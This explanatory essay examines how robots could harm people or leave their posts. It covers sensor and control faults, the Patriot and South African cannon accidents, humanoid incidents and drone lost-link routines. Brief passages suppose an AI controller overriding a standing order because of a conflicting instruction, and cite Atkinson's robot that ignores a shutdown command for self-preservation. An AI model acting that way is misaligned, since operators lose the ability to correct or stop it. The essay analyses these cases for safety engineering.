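# Whether advanced robots could go berserk or desert their posts, and how to estimate the chance

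## What would it mean for a robot to go berserk or desert its post?

Robots work in factories, warehouses, hospitals and armies, and many now act for long stretches without a person steering them. A robot goes berserk when it applies harmful force to its operators, to bystanders or to its own side. It deserts its post when, without a valid order, it stops doing its assigned job or leaves its assigned place. Either can happen by accident or at an outsider's command. AI models now steer some robots, so either could also happen because the model acts against its instructions.

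"Berserk" and "desert" are terms from descriptions of human soldiers. The berserkers of the Norse sagas were warriors who fought in a frenzy, and armies distinguish desertion from mere absence largely by intent. Applied to a robot, the terms describe only conduct, such as striking a guard or leaving through a gate. A camera can record that conduct but not a motive, and whether a robot has motives is an open question. Limiting the terms to conduct also helps investigators, because calling the machine angry or disloyal assumes one explanation among several, usually before anyone has inspected the inside of the machine.

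### Where the worry comes from

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*) introduced the word "robot" in 1921, from the Czech *robota*, which means drudgery or servitude. His robots are artificial people, biological rather than mechanical, who are made in a factory as workers and eventually rebel against their masters. Later science fiction gave the machines weapons. In 1963 Fred Saberhagen began his stories about "berserkers", ancient war machines that have exterminated their own makers and treat nearly everything else alive as an enemy. Čapek's robots rebel against their servitude, while Saberhagen's machines are weapons that went on to attack far more than the enemy they were built to fight.

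*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, lists "robots running amok" as a technical challenge, alongside others such as telling combatants from civilians. It describes several ways a robot might break free of its programming: its own learning, building other robots without the constraints, malfunction, programming error, and deliberate hacking. Lin and his colleagues considered hacking a near-term possibility, but thought robots that build other robots or evolve out of their programmed morality were a long way off.

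They also separated how bad a harm would be from how likely it is, which people often confuse. A ten-kilometre asteroid could end the human species, but the chance of one arriving is low. For robots, they left open both the probability of harm and how certain anyone could be in estimating it. They did have a real case, a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned and killed nine South African soldiers in 2007. They remarked with some surprise that the Pentagon's roadmap for unmanned systems up to 2032 did not contain the word "ethics".

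### Robot, operator and AI controller

*Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks without human intervention, based on the machine's current state and sensor readings. ISO classes a remotely operated manipulator arm as a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

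Lin and colleagues draw nearly the same line. They define a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts. This excludes a remote-controlled toy car but includes the Air Force's Predator drone, which makes some navigational decisions itself even though people do most of the flying. By "thinks" they mean that the machine makes some decisions without an outside controller. They leave aside whether it understands anything, and they allow that its program and surroundings may determine everything it does. They also considered measuring autonomy by how long a machine can run before it has to check back with a person, but they set that measure aside for questions of risk. It would give a landmine infinite autonomy because a landmine never checks back, even though it selects nothing, and they were interested in the risk from machines that can make choices nobody foresaw.

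The 2021 standard defines an operator as the person whose task is to start, monitor and stop the robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a draft revision, adds changing the robot's parameters and programs to those tasks. Both definitions describe whoever is at the controls. For desertion, the operator must be the person or organisation entitled to give the robot orders. A thief with the password could start, monitor and stop the robot but would not be its operator.

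The AI controller is the AI model that chooses the robot's actions. ISO's term "robot controller" is broader and covers all the hardware and software that govern the machine, including power control. We need the narrower term because the AI model and the rest of the system can fail separately. A motor can run out of control even when the AI model issues sensible commands, and the model can send a robot into a crowd when all its motors work properly. Safety standards are only beginning to deal with such models. The International Electrotechnical Commission's draft *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) adds definitions for artificial intelligence to a standard whose previous edition dates from 2010.

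### One robot, four causes

Suppose a four-legged robot guards a warehouse yard at night. It patrols the fence, reports what its cameras pick up, and has a standing order to stay inside until the security firm that runs it calls it in. At ten past three one morning, it walks out of the gate and down the road. At least four different causes could produce the same recording of it leaving.

A robot may leave its post because a part has broken. For example, if rain gets into the satellite receiver, the software may calculate a position that is forty metres off. When it steers for the next point on the patrol route, the robot ends up forty metres away, on the public road. Its standing order hasn't changed, and its calculated position is still inside the fence.

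A robot can also fail when every part works but its design is wrong. For example, programmers might write a rule that sends the robot to the nearest charging point when its battery runs low. If the warehouse later installs a charger for its delivery vans across the road, and that charger is now the nearest, the robot will leave the site to use it. The program works as written, but the programmers did not think of a charger outside the fence. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, count this as a failure, like the wet receiver, because a system fails either when it departs from its specification or when the specification describes the job badly. More complicated programs leave more room for such errors. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) point out in *Robots in War* that it is a misconception that robots will do only what people have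 programmed them to do, because teams write programs of millions of lines, no member of the team knows the whole program, and parts of it interact in ways that nobody tested.

An outsider may have ordered the robot to leave. A burglar could buy an old maintenance password and use it to send the command that normally calls the robot in for repair, with a different address for the workshop. The command would pass every check in the software, and the robot would obey it. Avižienis and colleagues define an intruder as anyone who tries to exceed their authority. This includes corrupt insiders, so a guard from the day shift could also be the intruder. They add that an outside attack can do harm only where a weakness already exists inside, which in the warehouse is the password that nobody cancelled. An outsider's command therefore tends to depend on someone's earlier mistake, and investigators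 who stop when they find the mistake will miss the intruder.

The remaining possible cause is the AI controller. Suppose the hardware is sound, nobody has broken in, and the log shows that the model had the standing order among its inputs, worked out a route that complied with it, and selected the road instead. It might do this because the firm had also told it to keep a camera on a mast outside the yard working, and that camera had gone dark. Calling this a choice means only that the order figured in the computation, the robot was able to obey, and the model selected something else. It doesn't imply that the robot has feelings or awareness.

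The distinction between a bad design and a choice is not firm. People built and trained the model, so a sceptic can call whatever it selects a bad design, which is fair as a statement about responsibility. But the charger rule has no step at which the order to stay could have made a difference, whereas in the model the order conflicted with another instruction, and the model followed that one instead. An engineer can also repair the charger rule by rewriting a line, which may not be possible for the model.

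In 2008 Lin and colleagues argued that designers could rule this case out, because a properly programmed robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally" and would disobey only by mistake. Their argument depends on dividing the program into a part that learns better ways to achieve the robot's goals and a fixed part that holds those goals, including the laws of war. If an AI overwrote the fixed part, they called this "rampancy", and they wanted designers to avoid it at all costs. The argument is sound for a machine built that way, but an AI controller that consists of a single trained network has no obvious counterpart to the fixed part.

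A robot may also refuse an order because it is working as designed. In one scenario from Lin and colleagues, a commander orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and it refuses because it is programmed to keep civilian casualties low. Judged by its conduct, the robot has deserted its post, since it has stopped doing its assigned job, but it has done what its makers wanted. Lin and colleagues do not settle whether the commander or the robot should prevail.

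Going berserk can have the same causes as desertion. If the robot knocks down a night-shift worker in the gateway on its way out, its proximity sensor may have failed, or a rule may class anyone without a badge as an intruder. The burglar may have directed the robot at her, or the model may have chosen a path through her even though its data showed her position correctly.

### The analogy with mental illness

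Atkinson (2015), in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, tried to classify such behaviour differently. He started with fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and used human mental disorders as a guide to look for mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour in real machines.

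A planning program doesn't have time to examine every course of action or find every conflict between its goals, so it relies on rules of thumb. Atkinson conjectures that this reliance largely explains the failures peculiar to autonomous machines. In what he calls goal conflict, the program may relax a default rule to pursue a higher-priority goal, as HAL does when it gives up the crew's safety for the mission. In "indifference", the program drops a goal that a person gave it, either because other goals rank higher or because it calculates that it lacks the competence, and it looks apathetic to an onlooker. The guard robot would then desert its post by standing in the middle of the yard instead of patrolling. Atkinson also describes a robot that ignores a command to shut down because its built-in goal of self-preservation has higher priority.

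He acknowledges that the analogy has limits. He asks whether the fictional disasters could really happen, and answers "probably not" for many and "probably yes" for a few. He proposes mechanisms but reports no experiments. A diagnosis of this kind also describes a symptom without identifying its cause, since an "indifferent" robot may just have a flat battery. Calling the behaviour an illness suggests that the robot can suffer, which his account does not require. He notes that such behaviour can make a robot appear self-aware when it is not. The most useful part of his account is the mechanism. A machine with no faulty components could ignore a shutdown command because of how it ranks its goals, and engineers can look for that without any psychiatry.

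### Faults, failures and safety

Engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect in a part or a program, from a failure, which is the moment when the machine stops doing what it should. Avižienis and colleagues place an error between the two, meaning a wrong state inside the system that may or may not cause a failure.

In the guard robot with the wet receiver, the fault is a cracked seal, which can have no effect for months of dry weather. The error is the jump in the robot's calculated position when it rains and water reaches the circuit. The failure occurs when the robot crosses the gate line. If the software had compared the robot's position with a beacon on the gatepost, it could have rejected the bad reading and prevented the failure. If the security firm switches the robot off, that counts as a shutdown, not a failure, because someone with the authority to halt the robot did so intentionally.

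Reliability also differs from safety. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, while safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for people and surroundings. A robot that never starts is safe but provides no service. A robot specified to pin down anyone without a badge is reliable if it does so every night, but it is unsafe because it will also pin down an ambulance crew answering a call. Engineers therefore distinguish dangerous failures, which can injure someone, from failures that only stop the work.

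Going berserk is a failure of safety, while leaving the post is, in most jobs, a failure of reliability, and preventing one can make the other more likely. The usual way to deal with a violent robot is to stop it, but a guard robot that has stopped is no longer guarding. If its designers make it halt at the slightest doubt, it will cause fewer injuries but leave the site unguarded on more nights. Where the job itself protects people, as when a robot is holding up a patient, stopping can be the dangerous failure. Lin and colleagues noted a similar problem with military robots, where an enemy could exploit the kill switch meant to shut them off.

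### Chance per hour and chance per demand

The robot's steering runs continuously, so it is natural to state its chance of failing per hour of operation. In *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, a guide from the industrial controls maker Schneider Electric, the figure that matters for safety is the probability per hour that a safety-related system fails in a hazardous manner. An emergency stop has to work only when somebody presses it, so the measure for it is the average probability of failure on demand, which ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines as the probability that a device will be in a failed state at the time of a demand.

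A failure probability means little without its unit. A guard robot that works twelve hours a night would fail about four times a year if its chance of failure were one in a thousand per hour. An emergency stop that somebody presses five times a year would fail about once in two hundred years if its chance of failure were one in a thousand per press. Using a device can also cause it to fail. The probability of such a failure over a given period depends on how many times the device is called on, not on the length of the period, according to *Random Failure*, an entry in IADC's lexicon for the drilling industry.

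An hourly rate is a poor measure for an AI controller. If a model leaves its post only when the order to stay conflicts with another instruction, ten thousand nights without such a conflict are almost no evidence of how it will behave in one, so it makes more sense to measure the chance of desertion per conflict. An outsider's command is even harder to express as a rate. Failures caused by rain can be treated as independent from one yard to the next, but a burglar who finds a working password may try it on every robot of the same make in a single night.

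## Can a fault make a machine attack the people around it?

A fault can make a robot hit people even if nothing in its program concerns people. The motors that hold a humanoid upright, or swing a gun onto a target, are strong enough to injure someone, and they follow whatever the control program calculates from the latest sensor readings. When a reading is wrong, the motors push just as hard in the wrong direction.

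### How a correction turns into a blow

A walking robot keeps its balance by repeating a short cycle, often hundreds of times a second. Sensors measure the angles of its joints and the tilt of its body. The control program compares these measurements with a target posture, and the motors push to close the gap. In the simplest version, the push is proportional to the gap:

push = K × (target − measurement)

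In feedback control, a robot pushes to close the gap between its actual state and its target. The gain, K, sets how strongly it reacts to that gap. The method works because each push makes the next gap smaller.

Suppose a robot leans 10 degrees too far forward, and its control program corrects half of the measured lean in each cycle. The lean falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and so on. If a technician fits the tilt sensor back to front, a forward lean registers as a backward one. The same program still responds correctly to each reading, but it now pushes the robot further forward, and the lean grows to 15 degrees, then 22.5, then almost 34.

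Late readings can have a similar effect. Suppose the program removes the whole measured lean in every cycle, but the readings are two cycles old. When the robot comes upright, the program is still responding to the earlier lean and keeps pushing. The robot tips 20 degrees backward before the readings show it upright, then swings 40 degrees forward and 70 degrees backward. A real robot would have fallen by then. If the sensor instead sticks at "10 degrees forward", the motors keep pushing backward, because no movement of the robot can change the reading.

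A fall can upset the cycle even when every sensor works. A program for standing depends on the legs pushing against the floor to tilt the body. When the robot lies on its back, a leg swings through the air and the body stays where it is. The measurement is now very far from the target, so the motors may run at full power. The swinging limbs rock the body, which changes the readings and causes the program to reverse the push, so the robot appears to be thrashing.

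Designers can prevent this by having the program detect a fall and switch to a different routine, such as going limp. Many recent humanoids use a trained neural network for balance instead of a formula like the one above. The network still produces motor commands when the robot is in a posture that never came up in training, but nobody has checked what those commands will do.

Commands from a person can also go out of date. If the radio link fails just after the remote control sends "walk forward", the robot may keep walking and hit anyone in its way, unless its designers have programmed it to handle a lost link.

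A robot arm can push harder when a person is in its way. If someone's ribs stop the arm short of its target, a program without contact sensing detects only that the arm hasn't reached the target. It responds as it would if the arm were lifting a heavy box, by increasing the force.

### Why cutting the power can also hurt someone

The usual remedy for a fault in a factory arm bolted to the floor is to cut the power and let brakes lock the joints. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (current edition 2025), requires an emergency stop that a person can press and a protective stop that a safeguard, such as a switch on a gate, can trigger. General machinery standards allow an emergency stop either to cut the power at once or to bring the machine to a halt under power and then cut the power.

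A standing humanoid robot falls over if it loses power. ISO's draft standard 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". If someone presses the button to cut the power while a colleague is next to the robot, it may fall on the colleague. The robot could crouch or lie down before the power goes off, but that takes time and depends on the balance program, which may be the part that has failed. Cutting the power immediately is better if the robot is already thrashing on the floor, because it can't fall any further, so a button that always does the same thing will be wrong for one of these situations.

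Existing standards mostly do not cover this problem. In its description of the proposed standard, the British standards body BSI says that ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply in factories. ISO is also preparing a standard for industrial mobile robots, but it too excludes balancing robots and leaves them to 25785-1.

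In June 2026, 25785-1 was still a committee draft, so its text could change and no manufacturer had to comply with it. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid that performs for a crowd. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator.

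### The humanoid incidents of 2026

In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing ended up on its back in front of spectators, flailing its arms and legs. Videos show staff trying to hold it down and apparently struggling to switch it off (NDTV, 2026). The cause is much less certain. NDTV and Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) both wrote that the robot had "reportedly" lost its remote connection, but neither said who had established this, named the manufacturer or quoted it. Pulse Nigeria attributed the behaviour to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently. A malfunction is the more likely explanation, though a video cannot confirm it.

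A lost link would not be enough to make the limbs thrash, because a humanoid normally balances with its own sensors and computer. The robot must also have responded wrongly to the loss or to the fall. The footage would fit a balance program that kept correcting after the robot was down, a failed attempt to stand up, or a stored dance that kept playing. Investigators could use the robot's logs to distinguish these. For example, the motor commands would follow the tilt readings if they came from a balance program, but not if they came from a stored dance.

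It is also unclear what kind of emergency stop the robot had, or whether anyone used it. If the stop was a button on the same remote control, a single radio failure would have disabled both the steering and the stop, which is known as a common-cause failure.

A video that circulated around the beginning of June showed a different robot kicking a child at a public demonstration in China's Xinjiang region. Prada (2026) identified the robot as a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and reported that its spin kick hit a boy who was watching in the stomach (*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*). The boy doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured. According to Prada, the G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and its joints can produce more than 100 newton-metres of torque. At the end of a half-metre limb, that torque gives a steady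 push of 200 newtons, roughly the weight of a 20-kilogram sack, and a fast kick can hit harder.

The article's subheading attributes to "engineers" the claim that the robot was working "as intended", but the body text includes neither their names nor the claim. If they did say it, they may have been right in a narrow sense, because a robot performing a stored spin kick can hurt someone standing too close even when nothing malfunctions. The motors would have followed the target posture accurately, and the mistake would have been letting a crowd stand within reach of a robot that did not check whether anyone was there.

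The evidence from Saratov, in Russia, is weaker still. In a video from an electronics shop, a customer holds out his hand to a humanoid robot, gets no response and gives it a playful push. The robot takes up a martial-arts stance and kicks and punches towards him while two employees try to restrain it. The Greek news site Newsbeast reported that nobody had established whether the attack was real or staged for publicity. The robot was more likely running a stored routine, triggered deliberately or by accident, than correcting its balance. A balance correction after a push can involve a quick step and a swing of the arms, but not normally a fighting stance followed by a series of punches.

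Newsbeast also lists incidents that it regards as confirmed. A Unitree robot kicked its operator in the groin, a robot slapped a child during a dance, and another dancing robot broke plates in a California restaurant. Like the Xinjiang kick, these happened close to people, and several involved a performance. But people share such videos because they are startling, so we can't use them to estimate how often humanoids hurt anyone.

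### How often robots kill people at work

Official records are a better guide to frequency, although they mostly concern older and simpler machines. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) counted 41 deaths, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths, and in 78% the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. Many of the workers were doing maintenance.

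These deaths are a tiny share of all deaths at work. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) reports 4,585 workplace deaths in the United States in 2013. At Layne's average, robots would account for about one in three thousand of them.

Counts of deaths involving robots vary with the source and method. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 for 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found over a slightly longer period. Anandan, who writes for a robotics industry association, cites a search of reports from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace regulator, that found 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013.

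Injuries are more common. Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, which mainly led to amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly led to broken legs and feet. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* records 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, almost all of them in manufacturing. The two countries' figures are hard to compare because the American reports cover only severe injuries.

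None of these counts gives a chance of failure per hour, and humanoids have little operating history from which to estimate one. The counts also mix robots that malfunctioned with robots that worked as intended while a person was in the way. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a die-cast operator with 15 years' experience who died in 1984 after a hydraulic robot pinned him against a safety pole. His colleagues considered him among the most skilled at working with the plant's robots.

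Some accounts of these deaths attribute a motive to the robot. Kenji Urada died in 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Japan when a robot arm pushed him against another machine. *On Robots Killing People*, by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, repeats a description by Gabriel Hallevy, who wrote a book on AI and criminal law. According to Hallevy, the robot determined that pushing the worker was the most efficient way "to eliminate the threat".

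A newspaper report, quoted in a reader's comment on the essay, gives a simpler account. Unhooking the fence around the robot would have cut the power, but Urada jumped over the fence and accidentally brushed against the on-switch. Other workers could not stop the machine. This account explains his death without assuming that the robot could recognise a threat or even had a fault.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

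A weapon whose motors work properly can still fire on its own side if its computer misclassifies a friendly aircraft. The US Army's Patriot air defence system tracks objects in the sky by radar and classifies them by computer. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

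The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated such a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

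The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, covering models from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it. The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

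The Army reacted by having Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. This precaution played a part in the loss of the F/A-18 in early April, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of operator vigilance after the shootings. He reports that radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the units below him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

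An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. He argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that they knew they had engaged an aircraft. He blames the Army for relying on an automatic mode adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley had warned the Army about this kind of reliance in 1992, so he has a stake in the argument.

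Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, cites a different account of the F/A-18, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses. In that version, the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the operator approved the shot, he needed better information or the habit of questioning the computer, but if the order to ready the launchers set off an automatic shot, he needed a display that made the current mode obvious.

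Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made mistakes more likely. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft in the first 30 days of the war. If the computer mistook only one friendly flight in ten thousand for a missile, there would be about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, so nearly a third of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. An alarm can therefore be a poor reason to fire even if the classifier is right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time.

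The Army later changed how it used the system. According to Brookings, crews now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as one, so it would not have protected the Tornado, which the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. But Hawley adds that the Air Force has since kept the authority to approve any Patriot shot.

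### The South African gun of 2007

The official findings point to a broken mechanical part in the South African cannon accident, which Lin and colleagues treated as a real case of a robot doing harm. On 12 October 2007, at the army's training centre at Lohatla, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, told parliament that when the crew resumed firing, the gun swung left along the row and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in less than a second. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

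Mosiuoa Lekota, then the defence minister, also said that the guns were set to manual that day. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrels within safety boundaries. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and clamps it in position, so no program should have been moving the gun when it turned.

The press still suspected a computer. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) asked whether a software glitch was to blame for the "berserker". The Mail & Guardian's early report, *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described a computerised gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer tried to stop it. That description conflicts with Lekota's account of a single burst.

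In January 2008, a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. It found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono 2008, in *Lekota*). Investigators examined the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. This shared weakness is also relevant to the defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that many weapons could fail together.

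*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the police also ruled out software and negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive whom Engelbrecht interviewed, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and disconnect its power. If he was right, a broken pin started the movement, but the missing end-stops let the gun turn far enough to face the other crews.

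The software explanation persisted after the inquiry, and in 2023 Schneier and Ottenheimer still wrote of a "possible software failure". An estimate of how often autonomous weapons have attacked their own side should exclude this case or count it as a mechanical accident.

### Does the way software is developed explain such accidents?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that investigators of military accidents don't look back far enough. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) compares two established theories with his own. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little time to react. The theory of high reliability organisations holds that some organisations can run hazardous technology safely through experience, training and a willingness to learn from mistakes. Both mostly concern what happens after the armed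 forces start to use a system, whereas Ding looks at the years before that, when officials and contractors decide how its software will work.

Military software projects in the United States have usually followed the waterfall model, in which developers set the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system in sequence. The soldiers who will use it have little say until testing, when changes are expensive. Ding describes three ways this leads to accidents. Displays and controls can be hard to use under pressure. Developers may not find out how crews will use the system. And when testers discover a danger, it may be too late in the project to fix it.

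The Patriot's history gives him good evidence for the last of these. The problems with identifying friendly aircraft had come up in training exercises before the war, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Operational tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army didn't fix the fault or cover it in operator training.

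An earlier Patriot failure shows what can happen when developers misjudge how crews use a system. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot unit failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. Technicians knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

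Ding finds a similar pattern in the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had the correct altitude for the airliner, which was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, but his superiors had not added it.

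Other explanations also fit parts of the record. Ding concedes that the false missile track behind the F/A-18 shooting suits normal accidents theory, because it came from several radars interfering in a way that developers would have struggled to foresee. Hawley calls the Patriot shootings "normal accidents", although he also criticises the waterfall model. The crews were inexperienced, which fits the theory of high reliability organisations, but Ding replies that more experienced crews would still have had very little time and information to overrule the computer.

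Ding's choice of cases limits his argument. Three of his four main cases are accidents, all four are American, and he does not compare the accidents with waterfall projects that had none. The one success is the Air Force software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed a serious loading problem within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a software error in it would have been less dangerous than one in a weapon.

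Late contact with users can leave known dangers in place, as it did in the Patriot, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general explanation of such accidents. Late contact cannot explain the South African gun accident, in which a pin broke, although the manufacturer also kept a known danger from the gun's users by not telling them about an earlier failure.

### How much time there was to stop the machine

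None of these cases requires a motive to explain it. Where investigators established a cause, it was a broken part, a wrong input such as a false missile track, or a wrong setting such as a launcher in automatic mode. The Beijing robot may have failed for similar reasons, but nobody has published its logs. The Saratov video may be an advertisement.

The cases differ more in how long people had to intervene. The South African gun fired its burst in under a second, so an emergency stop that depended on a person could not have helped, but an end-stop could have, because it works without anyone noticing the danger. The people who fired on the Tornado had about a minute, but little information to justify holding fire. Those who fired on the F/A-18 could have aborted the interceptor only if they had realised that it was chasing the wrong target. In Beijing, the staff knew at once that something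 was wrong but still had trouble switching the robot off.

An emergency stop protects people only if someone can recognise the failure and reach the control before the harm is done, and if the control still works. A gun or a kicking leg may injure someone before anyone can react, so the protection has to be in place beforehand, as a limit on how far or how hard the machine can move, or enough distance between it and the crowd.

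## What makes a robot leave its post, and can an outsider order it to?

A robot can leave its post without anyone ordering it to. This often begins with a lost link, a failure of the radio or network connection between the robot and its operator. Hills, walls, distance and interference can break the connection. The operator can then no longer send orders, so designers store a routine for the robot to follow on its own. If the routine contains a mistake, or never starts, the robot may travel to a place that nobody chose.

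### What a robot does when it loses contact

The robot first has to detect that it has lost the link to its operator. In a typical design, the operator's station sends a short message several times a second, and each message restarts a timer in the robot. If the timer runs out, the control program treats the link as lost. A delivery robot that moves at 2 metres per second and waits ten seconds will travel 20 metres on its last command before the routine begins. If its designers cut the wait to half a second, a passing lorry could interrupt the signal long enough to trigger the routine.

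The simplest routine is to hold position. A ground robot stops, and a drone hovers or circles. This assumes that contact will return before the battery runs out, and that the robot can wait safely where it is, which it can't do on a level crossing. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, the roboticists Thierauf and Scheutz describe a variant for underwater robots, which can wait out an interruption but may keep moving to leave the area that caused it.

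A drone can also land immediately, but this is safe only if the ground below is level and empty, which the drone may be unable to check.

Of these routines, returning to base depends on the most assumptions. The robot needs correct positions for itself and the base, enough fuel to get there, and a clear path. Returning to base is also the only routine that deliberately sends the robot a long way, so an error in it can leave the robot farthest from where it should be.

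Suppose a survey crew flies a drone from one field on Monday and from another, 30 kilometres away, on Tuesday, but forgets to update the stored home position. When the link drops on Tuesday, the drone sets off for Monday's field, with every part working and the program following the routine exactly.

An aircraft can also fail to return because its program skips a step. A return routine might have the aircraft climb to a safe height, turn towards the base, fly there and land. If the program never reaches the turn, the aircraft keeps flying in the same direction. This could happen if the routine starts only in one flight mode and the operator had just selected another. Investigators can often distinguish this error from a wrong home position because the track continues along the previous heading instead of leading to a definite point on the map.

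### The helicopter that strayed towards Washington

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost control of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned Northrop Grumman helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kilograms), during a test flight in Maryland. The aircraft was one of six the Navy was testing for surveillance, and it was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, part of the Patuxent River naval air station, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*.

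FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the link failed about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter then flew about 23 miles (37 kilometres) north-northwest, away from its base, and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says it flew at 2,000 feet in the outer ring of the restricted zone, with no reported conflicts with manned aircraft. According to Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010), the crew regained control after about 20 minutes, when the helicopter was still about 40 miles from Washington. At its average speed of roughly 70 miles an hour, it could have reached the city in another 35 minutes.

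Reports differ on what the drone should have done. According to Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010), it was programmed to circle, while according to Flying, it was programmed to land. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* reports that a Navy spokesman, Commander Danny Hernandez, said the program should have made it return to the airfield immediately and land there. His account is the most direct, and it explains why some reporters wrote "land" and others "return".

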